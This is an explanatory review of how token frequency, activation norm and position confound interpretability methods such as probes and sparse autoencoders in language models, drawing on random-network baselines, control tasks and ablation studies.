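# Token frequency, activation norm and position as confounds in interpretability research

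## How frequency, norm and position enter a model's activations

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network using the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In a language model, these numbers form activations, with one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer. Researchers split activations into parts, edit them or train small classifiers on them, and then report that the model represents, for example, the truth of a statement or the identity of a person. But an activation also reflects how common its token is in the training text and where the token is in the input, and its length, called its norm, varies for separate reasons. Some of these reports may be mistaken because the method detected frequency, position or norm instead.

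All three get in through the ordinary workings of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### One token's path through the network

Suppose "Paris" is the fourth token of a sentence. The model looks it up in an embedding table, which holds one row of learned numbers for each item in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study heavily, each row has 768 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds until another layer removes it.

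Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. To update the vector for "Paris", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including "Paris", because a causal mask hides later tokens. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately.

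Neither block sees the stream as it is. The model first rescales each vector to a standard length, and only the rescaled copy goes into the block. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, slightly simplified, with F for the block and d for the number of dimensions:

x_new = x + F(RMSNorm(x)), where RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. Normalising the input to each block, an arrangement called "pre-norm", fixes the length of what the block reads but not the length of the stream itself. After the last block, the model normalises once more, and an output matrix, the unembedding, gives every vocabulary item a score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

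### Position

Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on token order. Shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so designers have to supply position separately. GPT-2 does this with learned absolute embeddings. A second embedding table holds one vector per position, and the model adds the vector for position t to the token's own embedding, which makes position a component of the activation from the start. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) writes this as e_t = E(x_t) + p_t.

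Most recent open models instead use rotary embeddings, which add nothing to the residual stream. Inside each attention head, the model rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and the key by an angle proportional to position. The dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on the positions only through the difference m − n.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces the absolute position information in a rotary model's activations to two sources, the causal mask and the first token. Under the causal mask, a head that scores all visible tokens equally gives each a weight of 1/4 at the fourth token and 1/100 at the hundredth, so the weights depend on absolute position even where the scores do not. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which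 token it is, and later tokens pick up that activation through attention.

Ruscio and colleagues predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, with a free parameter for every distance, and measured how much more of the variation absolute position explained. At the most affected head, it explained a further 5% in a Llama model, 11% in a Qwen model and 24% in a Mistral model. The effect is overwhelmingly concentrated in the first five positions and is small beyond the first 25. In Llama, it is about the same size on random tokens as on natural text, which rules out content as the cause.

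### Frequency

Token counts roughly follow Zipf's law, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its survey of frequency effects. The hundredth most common token appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one, and many tokens hardly appear at all. Researchers therefore commonly work with the logarithm of frequency.

This skew reaches the embeddings because training adjusts an input row only when its token appears. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in the training data with one that makes up a little under 1% of it. Under its assumptions, the squared gradients reaching the rare token's row, summed over a whole training run, are at most a hundred-thousandth of those reaching the common token's row. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that only the 100 most common words end training with vectors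 uncorrelated with their random starting values, and that tokens drift steadily throughout training towards an arrangement by frequency rank. Because common words are mostly grammatical words like "the" and "of", the paper could not determine whether frequency or grammatical role drives some of its results. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also found that the embeddings of frequent tokens settle first while those of rare tokens keep moving.

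Token frequency acts more directly at the output end, as *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes. Training lowers a token's logit a little each time it is not the correct next token and raises it a lot each time it is. Under plain gradient descent, these changes balance, on average, when the token's predicted probability matches its frequency in the data. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, rescales each change by a running estimate of recent gradients, which shifts the balance point for rare tokens. With either optimiser, a token's logit settles at a level that depends on its frequency.

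A frequency direction can arise from the way a model computes its output logits. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a sensible default logit for a token is the logarithm of its frequency plus a constant. The logit is the dot product of the final activation and the token's row w in the unembedding. If final activations share a common component c, the default is c · w, and training will tend to arrange the rows along c in order of log frequency. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so this ordering also appears in its input embeddings. Regressing log frequency on the table's rows gives weights that estimate the direction.

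Frequency also affects the length of embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that rare tokens have embeddings with higher variance, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's entries. Layer normalisation removes almost all of the difference in length, but the direction of the embeddings still reflects frequency. In one attention head, a term that sets how strongly the head favours a given token has a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency even after normalisation.

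### Norm

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth because each layer adds a vector to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest version of the argument. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is L and the norm grows roughly as √L. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that a real layer's output tends to correlate with the stream it takes as input, and that early in training the norm can grow almost in proportion to depth.

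Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41. That compounds to nearly a fivefold increase, where the √L rule would give just under threefold. Their favoured explanation, which they offer as a guess, is that blocks receive only normalised vectors, so it is easier to outweigh old content with something slightly larger than to cancel it exactly. They were surprised to find that the norm falls over part of the network in some models from the research group EleutherAI, so the claim in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that magnitude "inevitably increases" with depth in pre-norm designs is slightly too strong. Beam avoids the growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of blocks so far.

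Because of the normalisation, a block gets almost no direct information about the norm. Two streams that point the same way and differ only in length produce the same output, but that output turns the longer stream less when the model adds it back. An update of length 10, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by 45 degrees and a stream of length 100 by about 6. The norm therefore affects the computation even where no block reads it. Figliolia and Millidge treat this as a design flaw, since a layer cannot adjust its output to the particular token it is about to modify.

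The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues show that this map moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies. This produces what researchers call massive activations, which are values orders of magnitude above normal in a handful of dimensions. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produce massive activations when placed first, and they rarely do so anywhere else. The items that don't produce them in first position are mostly rare characters from little-used scripts, whose embeddings have barely changed from their initial values. So the norm of an activation can depend on position, and which tokens are exceptions depends on their frequency. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages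 because it behaved so differently.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. The researcher collects activations for texts where the answer is known, fits the probe, and tests it on texts it has not seen. For a numerical property y with predictions ŷ and mean ȳ, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

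R² is the share of the variance in y that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. On new data, the score can be negative if the probe predicts y less accurately than the mean does.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a property in mind. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set: x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with nearly all the coefficients z equal to zero. Each direction d, with its coefficient, is a feature, and the hope is that a feature corresponds to something a person can name. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give their GPT-2 SAEs 3,072 features and allow at most 64 to be active on any token. They score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained:

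FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. FVU is 1 − R² with the activation itself as the outcome. A probe's R² therefore describes how well activations predict some property, while an SAE's FVU describes how much of the activations the features fail to capture.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually look for one by disabling components and checking whether the behaviour persists. Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

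### Confounds and mediators

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has an internal signal for "the model knows this person". She gathers a thousand names of well-known people and a thousand of obscure ones, takes the activation at the last token of each name, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe classifies new names with 90% accuracy.

People who are written about often tend to have names made of frequent tokens. Token frequency therefore correlates with whether the model has learned anything about the person, and it also shapes the embedding, as described above. That makes frequency a confound, a variable that influences both the measured activation and the property the activation is said to reveal, and so can produce the link between them. A probe for whether the model knows a person might well reach 90% accuracy by learning only the frequency direction.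 It would fail on names whose token frequency doesn't match the person's fame, classifying an unknown John Smith as familiar and Srinivasa Ramanujan as unfamiliar. Position can also be a confound, because tokenisers tend to split rare names into more tokens, which puts the last token later in the sequence. The standard remedy is to choose famous and obscure names with the same distribution of token frequencies and test whether the probe still works.

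Matching names on frequency assumes that frequency is a confound, but it may be part of how the model recognises people. Heavy exposure to a name in training may leave a strong frequency trace in the name's activations, which later layers use to produce a confident answer. The trace is then a mediator, the variable through which exposure affects the answer. Matching on frequency would remove the mechanism the researcher was looking for, and she would report that the model has no such signal. She can't distinguish a confound from a mediator by the probe's accuracy, so she has to find out what the later layers do with the trace.

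### How much a linear fit can recover

In an appendix to their paper, Delisle and Tan measure how well these quantities can be read from activations. They took activations from the middle layer of eight models, fitted linear regressions on one set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on another. The regressions predicted outcomes including the log frequency of the current token and the log of its position, using either the whole activation or only its norm.

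| Model | Log frequency, full activation (R²) | Log frequency, norm only (R²) | Log position, full activation (R²) | Log position, norm only (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.169 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.916 | 0.001 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.926 | 0.001 | 0.926 | 0.201 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.936 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.933 | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.166 |
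| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.190 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.945 | 0.002 | 0.964 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.942 | 0.000 | 0.967 | 0.256 |

With the full activation, every R² is above 0.91. The same method reached only 0.65 for the entropy of GPT-2's next-token prediction, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. GPT-2, which uses absolute position embeddings, has the highest score for position, but the rotary models score nearly as high. The texts had at most 128 tokens, so the position scores don't cover long documents.

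Anyone can compute an activation's norm directly from the vector, so there is little need for a probe. The norm is also nearly linear in the activation, at least in Pythia-1.4B, where it correlates at above 0.999 with the activation's coordinate along the direction of greatest variance.

The norm-only columns are more surprising, because rare tokens start out with higher-variance embeddings, yet norm does not predict frequency by the middle of the network. This is probably partly because a dozen or more blocks have added their output by then, and the giant vectors at the first position swamp any subtler pattern in a linear fit. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, provide another part of the explanation. For each token, they split the mean squared norm of its activations into the squared norm of their average and the spread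 around that average. In the middle of BERT, an older model that normalises after each block, the common word "once" and the rarer "winked" have nearly the same total, 494 and 486. The average and the spread contribute 240 and 254 for "once", compared with 405 and 81 for "winked". Frequency is therefore reflected in where a token's activations lie and how widely they scatter, but not in their overall length. BERT's normalisation holds the total steady by design. The total varies more in GPT-2, though Yamagiwa and Shimodaira see a similar but weaker trade-off there.

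The norm's values of 0.17 to 0.26 for position seem to reflect mostly whether a token comes first. Delisle and Tan also tested 32 random directions individually, and in seven of the eight models, all but Gemma-2-9B, the better ones predicted position at least as well as the norm did.

How strongly frequency appears also depends on the method. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of BERT and two similar models, and measured how unusual each token was under it. Rarer tokens were more unusual, and this correlation was strong in the lower layers but much weaker in the upper ones. This result is compatible with the high regression scores in the middle layers, because a regression trained to predict frequency can still do so when frequency no longer dominates the overall distribution of activations.

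These results don't show that a model uses frequency or position. The researcher fits the regression weights, and later layers may not use the direction those weights pick out. High scores are expected by default, because content added to the residual stream stays there until something removes it. A trace left by the embedding table can still be decodable twenty layers later without having affected any prediction. To show that the model uses one of these quantities, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

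## The case that reported structure is inherited from the input

Information about token frequency can reach the middle of a network without any layer having computed it. The same could be true of much of the other structure that interpretability researchers report. On this view, the structure was already in the text or the embedding table, the layers passed it along, and researchers mistakenly attributed it to the model's computation. Researchers can test this with a null baseline, running the same analysis where the claimed computation cannot exist, such as on a model with random weights. If the finding appears there too, it is not evidence of anything the model learned to compute.

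### Two precedents

The argument is older than today's language models. In the mid-2010s, researchers studied how words change meaning by building a vector for each word in each decade from the contexts it appeared in. They measured change as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between a word's vectors in consecutive decades. This work led to several proposed laws, which held that frequent words change less, words with many senses change more, and words for typical members of a category (such as "robin" for birds) change less than words for untypical ones (such as "parrot").

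Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, repeated the analysis on text in which no word could have changed its meaning. They shuffled English fiction from 1900 to 1999 so that every "decade" held an even mix of the whole century. Frequent words still seemed to change less. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

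The cause is sampling noise. A word's vector is estimated from a limited number of contexts, so even two samples from the same year give slightly different vectors. For vectors of length 1, Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that the expected distance between two such samples equals the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. When the entries are counts of neighbouring words, this distance is smaller for more common words, so rare words seem to change more. Compressing the vectors with singular value decomposition, a routine processing step, can make the problem worse. In samples drawn from 1999 alone, the correlation between measured change and frequency was −0.295 for one standard kind of vector and −0.793 after compression to 300 dimensions.

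The laws did not disappear entirely. Frequency explained 67% of the variance in the real change scores and 56% in the shuffled ones, and the paper concludes that frequency probably plays a small part in real change. Adding the number of senses as a predictor raised these figures only to 68% and 60%.

Probes have a similar problem. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on may do well simply because it can tell which word it is looking at and has memorised that word's usual label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. Knowing grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising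 its label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a non-transformer language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise.

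A linear probe scored 96.3% on a null baseline, an untrained network that reads ELMo's trained word embeddings, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training that layer had achieved almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have used something else to reach a similar accuracy. A random model can therefore match a trained model's score for a different reason.

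Since a word's frequency is fixed, a probe that can learn an arbitrary label for every word can also learn each word's frequency. A hallucination probe, for instance, might rely on how rare the words in a question are. Position needs a separate control because the same word can appear anywhere in a text.

Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will recover the answer. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control,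 by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that high control accuracy depends on the activation as well as the probe, because a probe can't recognise a word unless the activation identifies it. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The argument is a good objection to using selectivity to rank probes. It matters less here, because a word's identity in the activation is the kind of inherited information that a baseline should catch.

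### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE has no labels to randomise, so the obvious baseline is to randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

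- the ordinary trained model
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight, where the noise has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding tables left in place
- the model as it was at step 0, before any training
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise as the embedding of each token every time it occurs, so that "Paris" never enters as the same vector twice

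They then scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE with "fuzzing". A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. The model then receives texts in which special characters mark certain tokens, and it uses the explanation to identify those in which the feature was active on the marked tokens. The score is again an AUROC, and a high score means that the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

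For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three randomised models overlapped at the layers tested, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised models did relatively badly at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. These scores are averages, so they don't show how much individual features vary. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar, with the randomised models closer to the trained model than to the control. Training the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much data did not change the pattern.

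The noise-filled models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, especially in the total size of the SAE's coefficients. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because their noise keeps the scale of the trained weights, which the step-0 weights lack. If they are right, an SAE's statistics look typical of a trained model partly because of the scale of the weights, which also influences how activation norms grow with depth.

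The trained and random models did differ on another measure. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and worked out what share p of its total activation fell on each vocabulary item. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p log p

A feature active on only one vocabulary item has zero entropy. In the trained models, entropy rises with depth, so later features respond to a wider range of tokens. In the randomised models, entropy is generally lower and does not rise in this way. In the control, where a token has no stable vector for a feature to respond to, entropy is high throughout.

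Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for individual features of Pythia-6.9B makes the difference clearer. In the randomised models, features that respond to more tokens tend to have worse explanations. The trained model also has features that respond to many different tokens and still have good explanations. These features are the hardest to explain as inherited from the input, and an average score doesn't show them.

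### Why token-specific features score well

A random network still receives the same embedding each time a given token appears, so each token adds a direction to the residual stream that recurs across texts. An SAE is trained to find recurring directions, and it can have enough features to give each token its own. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B have about 262,000 features, which is 64 times the model's 4,096 activation dimensions and roughly five for each token in the vocabulary.

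Such a feature is easy to explain, and the explanation is easy to check, because the scoring model only has to look for one word. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave this as the likely reason that random models score so well. The control supports this, since removing the stable embeddings lowers the score to near chance.

The explanations can also make these features sound more abstract than they are. One sampled feature from a randomised model is active on "small" in every example shown, but its explanation describes adjectives of size in general. Another is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its explanation describes people or entities with authority over something.

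A feature tied to one token is active about as often as that token occurs, so the activation frequencies of such features inherit the skewed distribution of token frequencies. A correlation between how often features are active and another of their properties could therefore be only an effect of token frequency.

The number of such features in an SAE depends on where and how researchers train it. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, found that token-specific features concentrate in layer 0. In that layer, they were about 46 times as common in a family of SAEs trained on Gemma models as in one of comparable scale trained on Llama models. The two families differ in training objective as well as language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But the gap makes a raw count of token-specific features weak evidence about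 a language model.

A token-specific feature in a trained model is also not necessarily inherited from the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same one-layer transformer. In the smaller SAEs, many features were active on a single token, such as a "P" that begins a word. In larger SAEs, the "P" feature split into many, each active on "P" in a different context and with different effects on the model's predictions. The small SAE had merged these context-dependent features into one that looked like a simple token detector.

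### What a random network can rule out

Heap and colleagues point out, against their own baseline, that a model with random weights still transforms its input. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse coefficients. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with nonlinearities, and found signs that such networks can make their inputs sparser. They also cite evidence that a transformer learns surprising algorithmic abilities when training adjusts only its embeddings. An SAE trained on a random model may therefore capture something real about that model.

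This reply weakens the claim that SAEs create spurious structure. It weakens the case for inheritance less, because that case requires only that whatever the random layers do was not learned.

The difference between trained and random models is also clearer in some settings. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like code, and the team could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens provides. Automated scores also differed between the two models. According to Heap and colleagues, earlier work on transformers trained on chess games found that SAEs extract meaningful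 structure far better from trained models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the nature of the data. In language, a rare concept often has a rare word of its own, so an SAE that finds the word seems to have found the concept. A knight fork has no such token, so a model has to compute it from the positions of the pieces. This explanation seems right for chess, but it doesn't explain why the gap in language models closes as the models get larger.

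They speculate that larger SAEs can represent more specific features. One of their own tests counts against this, because much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B got similar interpretability scores.

The LessWrong commenter offered a different kind of counterexample, a position-tracking feature in a trained model, which a random transformer supposedly would not produce. This probably depends on the architecture. If the model has position embeddings, as GPT-2 does, an SAE might find such a feature even in an untrained model.

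Bochkov, in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, trained language models with frozen input embeddings that carry no meaning. The models still learned to write coherent text, and they beat otherwise identical models with trainable embeddings on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Meaning in the later layers therefore doesn't have to come from the embedding table. The result doesn't show how much of that meaning comes from the table in an ordinary model, where the embeddings are trained.

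A random model can't serve as a baseline for some measures. "Loss recovered" compares how much worse a model predicts when SAE reconstructions replace its activations with how much worse it predicts when zeros replace them. A random model predicts badly in every case, so the comparison is uninformative, and a baseline has to leave the language model intact. This gap matters because loss recovered is one of the few standard measures that depend on what the later layers do with the activations.

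### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues introduced baselines of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The "frozen decoder" baseline keeps the directions at random values while the encoder trains. The "frozen encoder" baseline fixes the encoder's weights instead and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The "soft-frozen decoder" baseline lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

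Korznikov and colleagues compared these with fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. In the interpretability test, a language model uses an explanation of a feature to predict which texts activate that feature. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as a profession, and measures how well that feature classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French.

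The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. However, the best baseline differs from test to test, as the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
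| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is slightly too strong. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs per SAE. Some of the close editing results are also uninformative. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At two of the layers tested, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

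The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still turn each feature a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3. The causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, so the scores don't depend heavily on this freedom.

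These baselines are only indirect evidence on whether the reported structure is inherited from the input. The activations come from a fully trained Gemma, so even a random direction can pick up what Gemma has learned. With 73,728 features, some will line up with a given concept by chance. The results suggest that the directions an SAE learns add little to its scores on these tests, but they don't show that the structure comes from the input.

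Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a 100-dimensional vector, the sum of an average of 20 features out of 3,200, and each SAE could learn exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the SAEs found were almost all among the most frequent.

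When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, another type of SAE, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Heap and colleagues used TopK, so their SAEs may have been better than most at finding true features. But this advantage may not extend to real activations, because on Gemma, frozen TopK SAEs were about as competitive with their trained version as frozen SAEs of other types were with theirs.

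## The case that models use frequency, norm and position

A model can use a quantity in its computation even if that quantity comes from the input. If models use frequency, norm and position in this way, these are mediators, and removing them discards part of the explanation. There is reason to expect this, since without other information the best guess at the next token is a common one, and a model can predict a full stop more easily if it tracks how long the sentence already is. The direct evidence is good for norm and for frequency at the output, but the evidence for position is mostly circumstantial.

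### Frequency

The cleanest test of frequency is in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer of Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, so they could count its tokens. A neuron here is one entry of a feed-forward block's intermediate vector, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. When Pythia is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the overall distribution of tokens in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control this shift.

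They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. Then they undid one part of the change. Let v hold the log frequency of each vocabulary item, minus the mean of those logs, and let l and l′ be the logits before and after the replacement. The corrected logits are

l″ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the loss. They then restored the logits' original component along v, the direction of token log frequency, kept every other change, and measured the loss again. If most of the effect disappears, the neuron was acting mainly by raising or lowering tokens' logits in proportion to their log frequency. For some neurons, a substantial part of the effect disappeared, and replacing their activations also moved the model's predictions noticeably towards or away from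 the overall token distribution. Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons, and also found them in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

Whole dimensions of the last layer can have a similar role. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer. They then set these dimensions to zero and had each model predict the next token.

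| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
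| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers makes predictions less accurate and more varied, as expected if the outliers favour a few common tokens. Consistent with this, when all dimensions except its 36 outliers are zeroed, Pythia predicts only 195 different tokens, and it predicts "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Zeroing as many random dimensions as there were outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

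The outliers boost common tokens even when a rarer word is due. In passages where Pythia predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit for "the", roughly what they add to common tokens when those are the prediction. Pythia still predicts "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions outweigh them. The boost to common tokens is therefore nearly constant, and the rest of the layer corrects it according to context. Pythia also learns to favor common tokens before it has most of the outliers. After 500 training steps, it has only one outlier dimension but already overpredicts words like "the" and "and". By step 4,000 it has 38, though only 11 of them are among the 36 in the finished model.

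Three of the eight models don't fit the pattern. OPT and Gemma lose almost no accuracy after ablation, and StableLM loses a lot but its predictions become less varied. Macocco and colleagues also note that earlier work found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common tokens after ablation. Dedicated frequency dimensions are evidently common but not necessary.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to confounds is that they concern the frequency of the token a model might predict next, whereas a probe study usually has to worry about the frequency of the token the model has just read. The two frequencies could share a direction in a model that uses the same embedding table for input and output. But all five models that fit the pattern have separate tables, and the two with a shared table, OPT and Gemma, are among the exceptions. Even if a model's last layer relies on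 frequency, the model may still not use the frequency information found in its middle layers.

### Position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to position whatever the text is about. They ran encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code through each model and recorded how often each neuron was active at each of T = 2,048 positions. If f_p is that rate at position p, and f is the neuron's overall rate, the mutual information between activity and position is

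I = (1/T) Σ [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

with the sum running over positions. A neuron that is equally active everywhere scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons switch on and off over regular ranges of positions. Each neuron's ranges are shifted slightly from the next one's, so together the ten cover the whole text and none is redundant. The largest models have no such oscillating neurons and seem to track absolute position less precisely.

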